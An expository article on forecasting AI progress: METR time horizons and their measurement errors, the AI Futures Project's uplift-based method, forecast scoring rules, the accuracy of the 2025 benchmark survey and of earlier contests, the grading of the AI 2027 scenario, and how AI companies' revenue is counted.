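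Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and some people give up. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Even the measured times leave out failed attempts. Someone who quits after ten hours might have needed 15 to finish, but the average includes only the people who finished sooner.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon could actually be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

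The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is 50% too long, every horizon is also 50% too long, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks is more serious because it changes the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, the newest systems' horizons would be too low, and growth would look too slow. Overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths would have the opposite effect.

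METR also doesn't test every system. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and as of May 2026 METR had published no results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Even with better timing, it would be unclear what counts as one long task. METR requires a task to be a connected piece of work that people can't easily divide. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. Repairing a complicated program in which each fix reveals another fault is a better example of a long task.

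Cotra doubts that many tasks lasting months or years meet this requirement. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is easier to split, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and teams nearly always divide work that would take one person years.

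If every large project were a collection of short ones, AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would plan and assign the work while others carried it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time. On that measure, a project that a hundred people could do in parallel would no longer count as a very long task.

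### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They tested public models on work that matters for AI research, using tasks far longer than those in the previous set and others that are more open-ended.

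The longer tasks extend the chart's range. Faisal, again relying on The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This result is less precise than the older ones because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. A 40-hour horizon would be well above Cotra's January median and close to her 80th percentile. It would be less than half of her March guess, although newer models may score higher before the year ends. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with a four-month doubling time would have produced a close forecast.

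AI systems did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI capabilities for METR's researchers, who graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

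AI systems made some progress at designing tests. METR rated the best recent systems, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas systems a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal ratings give a forecaster little to extrapolate from. There are only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in them to remain hard to establish.

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the gap. It is much harder to reward a system for choosing a good research direction than for writing code that works, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. The horizon could therefore keep doubling on tasks that are easy to check while AI systems improve more slowly at the judgement that long research projects need.

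The new tasks also complicate the survey question, because open-ended tasks may well be harder for AI systems than their length implies. Lifland will have to decide whether the new set is similar enough to the old one to count. A doubling time of 3.6 months would fall between 3.5 and 4 months, a range that traders gave a 17% chance early in the year. However, The Information's figure may cover a different period from the one in the rules.

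### Will the doubling time keep shrinking?

A constant doubling time already produces very fast growth. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. To see what this would do, suppose the first doubling after Claude Opus 4.5 took four months and each later one took 10% less time:

| Time since Claude Opus 4.5 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
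| 1 year | 39 hours | 50 hours |
| 2 years | 308 hours | about 2,000 hours |
| 3 years | about 2,500 hours | about 18 million hours |

In the right-hand column, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. After one year the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement, so a forecaster who waits for clear evidence of steepening may not see it until very late.

The main argument for steepening is that large projects can be divided into smaller ones, so a system that can work for a month may already have most of the skills it needs to work for a year, such as planning, keeping records and noticing its own mistakes. Going from one minute to 12 minutes may require more new skills than going from one month to 12 months. In that case an infinite horizon isn't absurd, since it would mean only that the system succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length.

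A separate argument is that AI systems are speeding up AI research. If Cotra is right that this speedup compounds, horizons could grow faster even if long tasks are as difficult as they look.

In its original paper, METR compared several curves for the length of tasks that models from 2019 to early 2025 could complete. A constant doubling time fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. The faster pace may not last, because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing so quickly once it is large.

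Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. The increase in difficulty from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much smaller than the increase from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

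GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, so part of the rapid growth that followed was across the easy stretch. Growth didn't slow after that, though one might have expected it to. Between February and November 2025, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 320 minutes, doubling about every 3.7 months. Fithian's analysis implies that AI systems had to improve faster to keep up that pace. His result also shows no sign that tasks lasting several hours become easier relative to their length, which the argument for steepening predicts. But very few of METR's tasks take more than a day, and the argument is mostly about tasks lasting weeks or months.

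### Why the AI Futures Project looks at other measures

The AI Futures Project originally relied on the time horizon to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than do without it.

By mid-2026 the group's forecasters regarded this method as badly flawed. They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they disagreed strongly about how much the trend would steepen. If one forecaster requires a horizon of one working month and another requires three working years, the second forecast is later by about five doublings, or about 21 months if each doubling takes four months. The gap could be much shorter if the doublings are getting faster.

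The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It extrapolates the part of the uplift above 1, because a factor of 1 means no gain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the group, estimated that the current uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. The group's full model puts the required uplift at 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. Disagreement about the required uplift therefore changes the forecast much less than disagreement about the required time horizon does.

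Disagreement about the starting point matters more, because uplift is hard to measure. METR's developer study gave a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which would mean that the part above 1 was doubling every two months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because other researchers he trusts thought growth was slower.

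The forecasters admit that the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and they still give some weight to it and to the revenue of the leading AI company. The change of method has made little difference to the forecast dates so far. Kokotajlo's forecasts from horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same dates, though his own guesses were among the inputs to all three.

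## How forecasts are pooled and scored, and how accurate they have been

The AI Digest survey combines several hundred forecasts by taking the median of respondents' central estimates, each of which is the median of that person's own expectations. The AI Futures Project calls the result the aggregate forecast.

Suppose five people predict scores of 20%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 98%. The pooled forecast is the median, 40%. It stays the same if each score is expressed as the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, because the same forecast is in the middle on either scale. An average would depend on the scale. Averaging the scores gives 50%, while averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back to a score gives 58%.

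The pooled median doesn't show how unsure the forecasters are. If a hundred people all predict 40% but each thinks the answer could easily be 10% or 80%, their central estimates agree perfectly even though nobody is confident. To measure that uncertainty, the organizers need to ask respondents for 80% intervals or whole distributions.

### How a market produces a distribution

A prediction market can supply a whole distribution if it divides the possible answers into ranges and lets people trade on each one. The prices, which should add up to about 100%, are the traders' probabilities. Manifold ran a small version of its FrontierMath market in February 2025, in which 14 traders could win cash prizes. The larger play-money market used the same ranges, and its prices in the autumn were very different:

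| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | February (14 traders) | Autumn (113 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

The median is the point where the probabilities, added up from the lowest range, reach half. In February the first four ranges held 42% of the probability, so the median was in the fifth, at about 56% if the probability is spread evenly within that range. By the autumn the median had dropped below 35%. The actual result was 40.7%, so the traders' median was too high in February and too low by the autumn.

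The answer ranges in a market limit how precise its forecast can be. In an earlier version of the same question, the top range ran from 30% to 100%. After OpenAI announced o3, traders gave that range an 89% probability, and nobody could tell from the prices whether they expected a score of 35% or 95%. Manifold directed traders to a new market with better ranges.

### Rewarding forecasters for being close and suitably unsure

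A scoring rule turns a forecast and an answer into a number. For a market where the possible answers are ranges, the simplest good rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the range containing the answer. A probability of 60% scores −0.5, 12% scores −2.1 and 1% scores −4.6. A forecaster who gave that range a probability of zero scores minus infinity.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a score of −0.67 from reporting 60%, but −0.98 from exaggerating to 90%, because the large loss if the event doesn't happen outweighs the small gain if it does. On the FrontierMath question, the prices in February would have scored −2.1 and those in the autumn −2.4. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the six ranges an equal chance would have scored −1.8.

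The survey asked for a central estimate and an optional 80% interval, and Lifland chose how to score them. According to Epoch AI, leaderboard scores run from about −6 to 2, and two large groups of respondents averaged close to zero. That pattern suggests a logarithmic rule that compares each person with the other respondents, since such a rule allows much larger losses than gains.

Another standard rule, the interval score, is easier to work through by hand. It adds up penalties, so a lower total is better. For an 80% interval from l to u:

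penalty = (u − l) + 10 × (distance from the interval to the answer, if the answer lies outside)

With the FrontierMath answer of 40.7%, four imaginary forecasters would have done as follows:

| 80% interval | Width | Penalty for missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–50% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 42–46% | 4 | 10 × 1.3 = 13 | 17 |
| 10–80% | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 55–60% | 5 | 10 × 14.3 = 143 | 148 |

The third forecaster's interval contained the answer but was too wide to be of much use. The second forecaster missed narrowly and scored far better. The fourth was confident and wrong, the combination that scoring penalizes most.

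Because of the factor of 10, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting an interval that they believe has an 80% chance of containing the answer. Lowering the upper end by one point always reduces the width by one point, but it adds ten points to the penalty whenever the answer lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the answer has a 10% chance of lying above the interval. The same holds at the lower end, which leaves an 80% chance that the answer lies inside.

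### The 2025 benchmark forecasts

Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's own posts and newsletter. Binksmith and colleagues say that well-known researchers, including Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, shared their forecasts publicly, and that some of these researchers' followers may also have taken part. Anyone who read those forecasts before responding did not make a fully independent estimate.

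Half of the respondents thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else.

| Benchmark | Baseline shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
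| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the original baselines would have missed by 40 points, and one of no change from the higher baselines shown after o3 would have missed by 30. The respondents therefore predicted most of the year's progress, though less of it on Cybench and OSWorld.

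Fewer people answered the same questions on Metaculus. In February 2025, the forecasts in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* were 1.25 for RE-Bench, 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench, 70.8% for OSWorld and 65.7% for FrontierMath, with 8 to 15 people answering each question. These were closer to the actual results than the survey respondents' forecasts on Cybench and OSWorld, and further off on the other three. The average miss on the four percentage tests was 12 points, so neither group was clearly more accurate.

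The small cash-prize markets had a similar record. The median in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025* was between 75% and 85%, as was the actual score. In Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, which covered RE-Bench, the median was about 1.26, somewhat too high. Only seven people had traded on the first market and six on the second, so one or two traders could have moved either median.

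### Why respondents missed on Cybench

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left and found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating from past scores or explaining how the difficulty led to their forecasts. Others overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish a high score on a hacking test.

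The outdated baseline probably contributed to the error as well. Respondents saw a best score of 35% when the true figure was already 45%. Their median forecast was 27 points above the baseline shown, and the same rise from 45% would have given 72%. If respondents made their forecasts by adding an expected gain to the baseline, the wrong starting point accounts for half of the 20-point miss.

The result is slightly uncertain. Cotra notes that Anthropic had re-created only 39 of the 40 tasks and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Its score on the full set would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether it solved the missing task.

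Forecasters disagreed about what made OSWorld tasks difficult. Those with high forecasts thought the obstacles were mostly engineering problems that more effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on understanding images, which language models were weak at. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks the argument about images is overstated, because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, but he doubts that many people knew this at the time.

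### Who did best

Cotra finished third, although she thought her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her result is more impressive because she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3.

The overall ranking partly reflects when people answered, because those who answered after the o3 announcement had a clear advantage. The AI Futures Project reports that Thomas Larsen, one of its staff, came 16th of 413 overall and 14th among the 275 people who answered after the announcement. So 14 of the top 16 came from that group, and only two from the 138 who answered earlier. If timing had made no difference, about five of the top 16 would have come from the earlier group.

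Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. Their average score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents with earlier dates tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But people can also disagree about how much benchmarks matter, so someone may forecast rapid gains on every test and still think human-level AI is decades away.

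### Risk levels and public concern

The questions about OpenAI's risk scorecard asked for probabilities instead of scores:

| Would OpenAI report a higher level by the end of 2025? | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (Low to Medium) | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (Medium to High) | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy (Low to Medium) | 65% | Yes |
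| Persuasion (Medium to High) | 40% | No answer |

Such forecasts are often graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0. The respondents scored 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12 on the three settled questions, an average of about 0.26. That is no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. With only three questions, a different ruling on one of them could change this result.

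The 0.49 comes from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, which is one way to reach the High level. Epoch AI's reviewer agrees, but the respondents also did not expect models to give much help to people with only basic training, and such help was enough to settle the question. Metaculus members made the same mistake in February, with a forecast of 25%.

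Respondents overestimated public concern. In Gallup's polls, under 0.5% of Americans had been naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the official answer was 0.625%. In April 2025, 2% of Americans named education or crime, so respondents were predicting that AI would become a mainstream political worry within a year. Some forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety concerns to attract attention. Others probably just picked a small round number.

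The question's wording may also have hidden part of the change, because a person can worry a good deal about AI and still name the cost of living as the single most important problem. Cotra would have preferred to track AI's typical rank among people's concerns, but knew of no regular poll that measured it.

Respondents made the opposite mistake on company revenue, where the median forecast was only about half the result.

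### How many intervals contained the answer

If respondents judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain the answer over many questions. This property is called calibration. Epoch AI counted the following shares on the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Valid intervals | Share containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
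| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |

Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result after writing its analysis, so the OSWorld share may refer to the earlier figure of 66.3%.

Overall, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the answer. This is close to what perfect calibration would produce, but the intervals concern only five answers, so they are far from independent. Chance could therefore have moved the share by more than three percentage points, which would be rare with 684 independent trials.

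In an extreme case, the share of people whose intervals contain the result can depend on a single task. If all 130 people had given an interval from 40% to 80% for Cybench, the result of 82% would have fallen outside every interval, making the share 0%. If Claude Opus 4.5 had solved one task fewer, the share would have been 100%, though everyone's judgement would have been the same.

Real respondents differ, so the effect is weaker, but it remains large. The number of independent intervals that would provide as much information is roughly:

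n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of intervals and r is the correlation between two people's successes on the same question. With a correlation of 0.3, 130 intervals are equivalent to just over three independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about nine. The Cybench share is a sign of shared errors, since 130 independent and well-calibrated intervals would very rarely produce a share as low as 70%.

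The five questions are also not independent. Systems that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, and Binksmith and colleagues found that respondents' answers to most questions were positively correlated. An unexpectedly strong model late in the year could therefore push several results above respondents' intervals at once. A researcher would need well over a hundred independent questions to distinguish forecasters who are right 80% of the time from those who are right 70% of the time.

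Fewer than 40% of those who answered each benchmark question gave a valid interval. Those who did may have been more careful than the others, in which case the figures make the whole group look better than it was.

### Two earlier contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organized a contest to forecast AI benchmark scores for mid-2022. The best system at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57%, and the result was just over 67%.

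A larger exercise followed in 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have since been settled. The figures below are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

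| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did much better than the superforecasters on a logarithmic score. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give the probability of all four happening, and the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That factor exaggerates the difference in skill, because the outcomes all depended on better language models and so were clearly not independent. The experts' forecasts were not good either, since they gave the Olympiad result less than a one in eleven chance.

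The same people overestimated progress in other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the low AI forecasts did not come from a general distrust of technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such formulas tend to predict well. Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but they showed no advantage over extending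 the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views about human extinction and other long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI sooner had similar scores to those who expected it later. A good record over a year or two therefore gives little reason to prefer someone's forecast for 2040.

### Grading a whole scenario

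The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland co-wrote. A scenario contains many linked predictions, so the group measures how fast events are moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

Company valuations are one example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation around October, after six months, or at about a third of the predicted pace.

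AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. The graders first averaged the predictions within each category, because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest measures. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Forecasters in the survey had also overestimated scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

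The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the original graph showed, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. For uplift, the forecasters now think that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so part of the shortfall existed before the scenario began.

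In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and advances to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted dates were later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By mid-2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, so the poor result on SWE-bench Verified no longer lowered the figure. The two grades therefore can't show how much events sped up in between. The scenario's writers also chose the measures and weights, although they published the individual predictions and results from the first grading for others to check.

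### Why the 2025 forecasts were more accurate

The survey's respondents came much closer to the results than forecasters had in 2021 and 2022, possibly because they were looking only a year ahead, whereas the Olympiad result came three years after the tournament. But Steinhardt's forecasters were looking less than a year ahead and still missed the MATH score by 37 points.

Forecasts made closer to the deadline were not always more accurate. The Metaculus forecast for *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025* later stood at 82.6%, almost exactly the official answer and 12 points above the forecast from February, though some Metaculus members may have seen the final score by then. On FrontierMath, Manifold's traders gave the correct range a lower probability in the autumn than the smaller group had in February.

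The timing of o3's announcement helped accuracy more than how far ahead people were forecasting. People who answered before the announcement underestimated the FrontierMath score by about 30 points, the same kind of error forecasters made on MATH in 2021. Most of the survey's respondents answered afterwards, when they had already seen the kind of jump in scores that earlier forecasters failed to predict.

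Respondents could also see clearer trends than forecasters had in 2021, at least on some tests. But a clear trend did not guarantee a good forecast, as the revenue question shows. Extrapolation also doesn't explain the survey's success on RE-Bench, where its median was almost exactly right and the formal trend forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was much too low. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the trend forecast and the survey's median missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

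Differences between the groups probably matter too. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives several reasons to discount the superforecasters of 2022. They answered before ChatGPT appeared, seemed to know little about AI and had proved their skill mainly on near-term political events. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that human-level AI existed. Half of the 2025 respondents expected such AI by 2030.

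A group that expects rapid progress will do well in a year of rapid progress, whether or not it understands the causes. But the respondents who predicted the earliest dates for human-level AI did no better than the rest. Knowing the field may have helped more than optimism did, as it did for the experts in 2022. Many respondents may also have known that earlier forecasters had been too cautious, and raised their forecasts.

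Forecasters can also score well by luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains how correlated questions can reward a gamble. In 2023, someone could have picked a winner for the 2024 US presidential election and answered every question about politics in 2025 as if that candidate had won. With even odds, this strategy has a 50% chance of an excellent score and is much more likely to top a leaderboard than careful forecasting. In the AI survey, a general bet on fast progress would have raised all five benchmark forecasts.

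The pattern of errors suggests that luck of that kind isn't the whole explanation. If the forecasts had all depended on one shared bet, they should have missed mostly in the same direction, but respondents were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast is more likely to have been luck. Its median of 40% combined low forecasts from before o3 with high ones from afterwards, so it depended on how many people happened to answer in each period. If the survey had opened three weeks later, the median would probably have been around 50%.

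Cotra's record shows that a single good year proves little. She came third in 2025 with benchmark forecasts that were mostly too high. By November 2026, her forecasts for that year's top ECI and longest time horizon both looked too low.

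## What counts as AI revenue in a forecasting question

Respondents to the 2025 survey did worse on revenue than on any of the benchmarks, with a median forecast of about half the official answer. Part of the error arose because the organizers showed an outdated starting figure. AI companies also differ in how they count a sale, and in September 2026 the choice of method made a difference of about $20 billion a year at OpenAI alone.

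### Annual and annualized revenue

Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, and it measures how fast money is coming in at a given moment. A calendar year's revenue is the total for all 12 months. The two are equal if sales never change but differ widely at a company that is growing quickly.

Suppose a company sells $1 billion worth of AI services in January, and its monthly sales rise in equal steps to $3 billion in December:

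| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| January's sales × 12 | $12 billion |
| Sales for the calendar year | $24 billion |
| December's sales × 12 | $36 billion |

If sales instead grow by the same percentage every month (about 10.5%), the calendar year's total is only $22 billion, because more of the growth comes late. The December figure is still $36 billion. For steady percentage growth, a forecaster can convert roughly between the two measures:

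calendar-year revenue / annualized revenue at year-end = (1 − 1/g) / ln g

Here g is the factor by which revenue grows over the year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio is 61% if revenue triples and 39% if it grows tenfold. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualized revenue of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was just under $4.6 billion, about half as much.

A forecast of annualized revenue is not directly comparable with a projection of revenue for a full year. FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue be as of December 31, 2026?* defines the answer as December's advertising revenue multiplied by 12, and gives a median of about $1.8 billion. OpenAI had earlier projected $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for the whole of 2026. Annualized advertising revenue was $1 billion at the end of August, so if sales rose all year and reached the December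 forecast, the total for 2026 would be at most about $1.3 billion. OpenAI would then miss its projection by at least about $1.2 billion, rather than the $0.7 billion difference between the projection and the forecast.

Cotra admits that she confused the two measures in the 2025 survey. She forecast about $17 billion, far below the official answer of $30.4 billion. At first she blamed the confusion, because the companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion. She then realized that it had probably made no difference, because she had multiplied the survey's annualized baseline by the growth she expected, which made her answer an annualized figure too.

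Lifland makes the same argument about the other respondents. Epoch AI also looked for signs of confusion in the 33 explanations people wrote for their revenue forecasts. Nine mentioned annualized revenue, two were clearly about the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

### The wording of the survey's question

Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) reproduces the 2025 question. Forecasters had to predict the sum of the three companies' "publicly reported annualized revenues by December 31st 2025", in billions of dollars.

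A judge could read this in two ways. One is to add up the latest figures that were public by 31 December, even if they described sales in October. The other is to wait until the new year for figures on December's sales. Cotra took the second approach when she forecast the same sum for the 2026 round, defining it as December revenue multiplied by 12. The choice matters because revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, or about 14% a month. At that rate, an October figure would be 23% lower than a December one.

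Private companies don't have to publish their sales, so most figures become public through announcements or leaks. Epoch AI combines company disclosures and media reports in its revenue records. Manifold's question *Will Anthropic's revenue run rate overtake OpenAI's in 2026* accepts direct disclosures and reports from "credible sources" such as The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters.

Reported figures are usually round numbers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly $20 billion and Anthropic's $9 billion. xAI's was below $1 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). These add up to less than $30 billion, but the official answer was $30.4 billion. Rounding could explain the gap, and it also makes the digit after the decimal point in the official answer unreliable.

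### The outdated baseline of 2025

The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, about three months before the first respondents saw the survey. Epoch AI later estimated annualized revenue at the end of 2024 to be about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and about $0.9 billion for Anthropic. The corrected total of $6.4 billion is 36% higher than the baseline, even without xAI.

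Anyone who forecast by multiplying the survey's baseline also multiplied its error. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the survey's baseline and $19.2 billion from the corrected one. The median forecast, $16 billion, was 3.4 times the survey's baseline. The same multiple of the corrected baseline would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline may account for around 40% of the shortfall.

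It also makes growth in 2025 look faster than it was. Revenue rose 6.5-fold from the survey's baseline but only about 4.8-fold from the corrected one.

### Gross and net revenue

Many customers buy AI services through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which keeps part of the payment. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $16. An AI company that reports gross revenue records $100 in sales and $16 in expenses, while one that reports net revenue records $84 in sales. The profit is the same either way, but gross revenue is 19% higher than net revenue.

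Anthropic reports partner sales gross, counting the full amount customers pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the choice depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal, and OpenAI regards net revenue as more accurate. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

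Subtracting payments to cloud partners makes a modest difference to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic pays these partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and such sales made up half of its revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The partners' share was therefore about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. If that share was the same in July 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion, the net figure would have been about $60 billion.

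### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, to almost $70 billion. The figures came from people familiar with the company's finances, and other news outlets published similar ones. OpenAI's annualized revenue appeared to have passed Anthropic's July figure.

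Nine days later the Financial Times reported a much lower number. A person familiar with the matter then told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion. The difference came from how OpenAI counted its revenue. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the $70 billion figure came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. For that comparison, OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue by counting sales through partners the way Anthropic does.

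The adjustment is surprisingly large. The extra $20 billion is 29% of the grossed-up total, while partners' fees were only about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's partners may keep a much larger share of what customers pay, or OpenAI may leave some partner sales out of its usual figure. Mills describes OpenAI as recording its share of certain sales, but KSL reports that OpenAI does not include revenue from sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. Something else may also have contributed, because KSL's source said only that the discrepancy "mainly" came from the attempted comparison.

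OpenAI's actual second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion annualized, is a rough check. If revenue grew by 70% over the summer to an annual rate of $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion, which fits well. If it grew to $70 billion, it started from about $41 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the second quarter unless sales rose very steeply in June or OpenAI was counting them differently.

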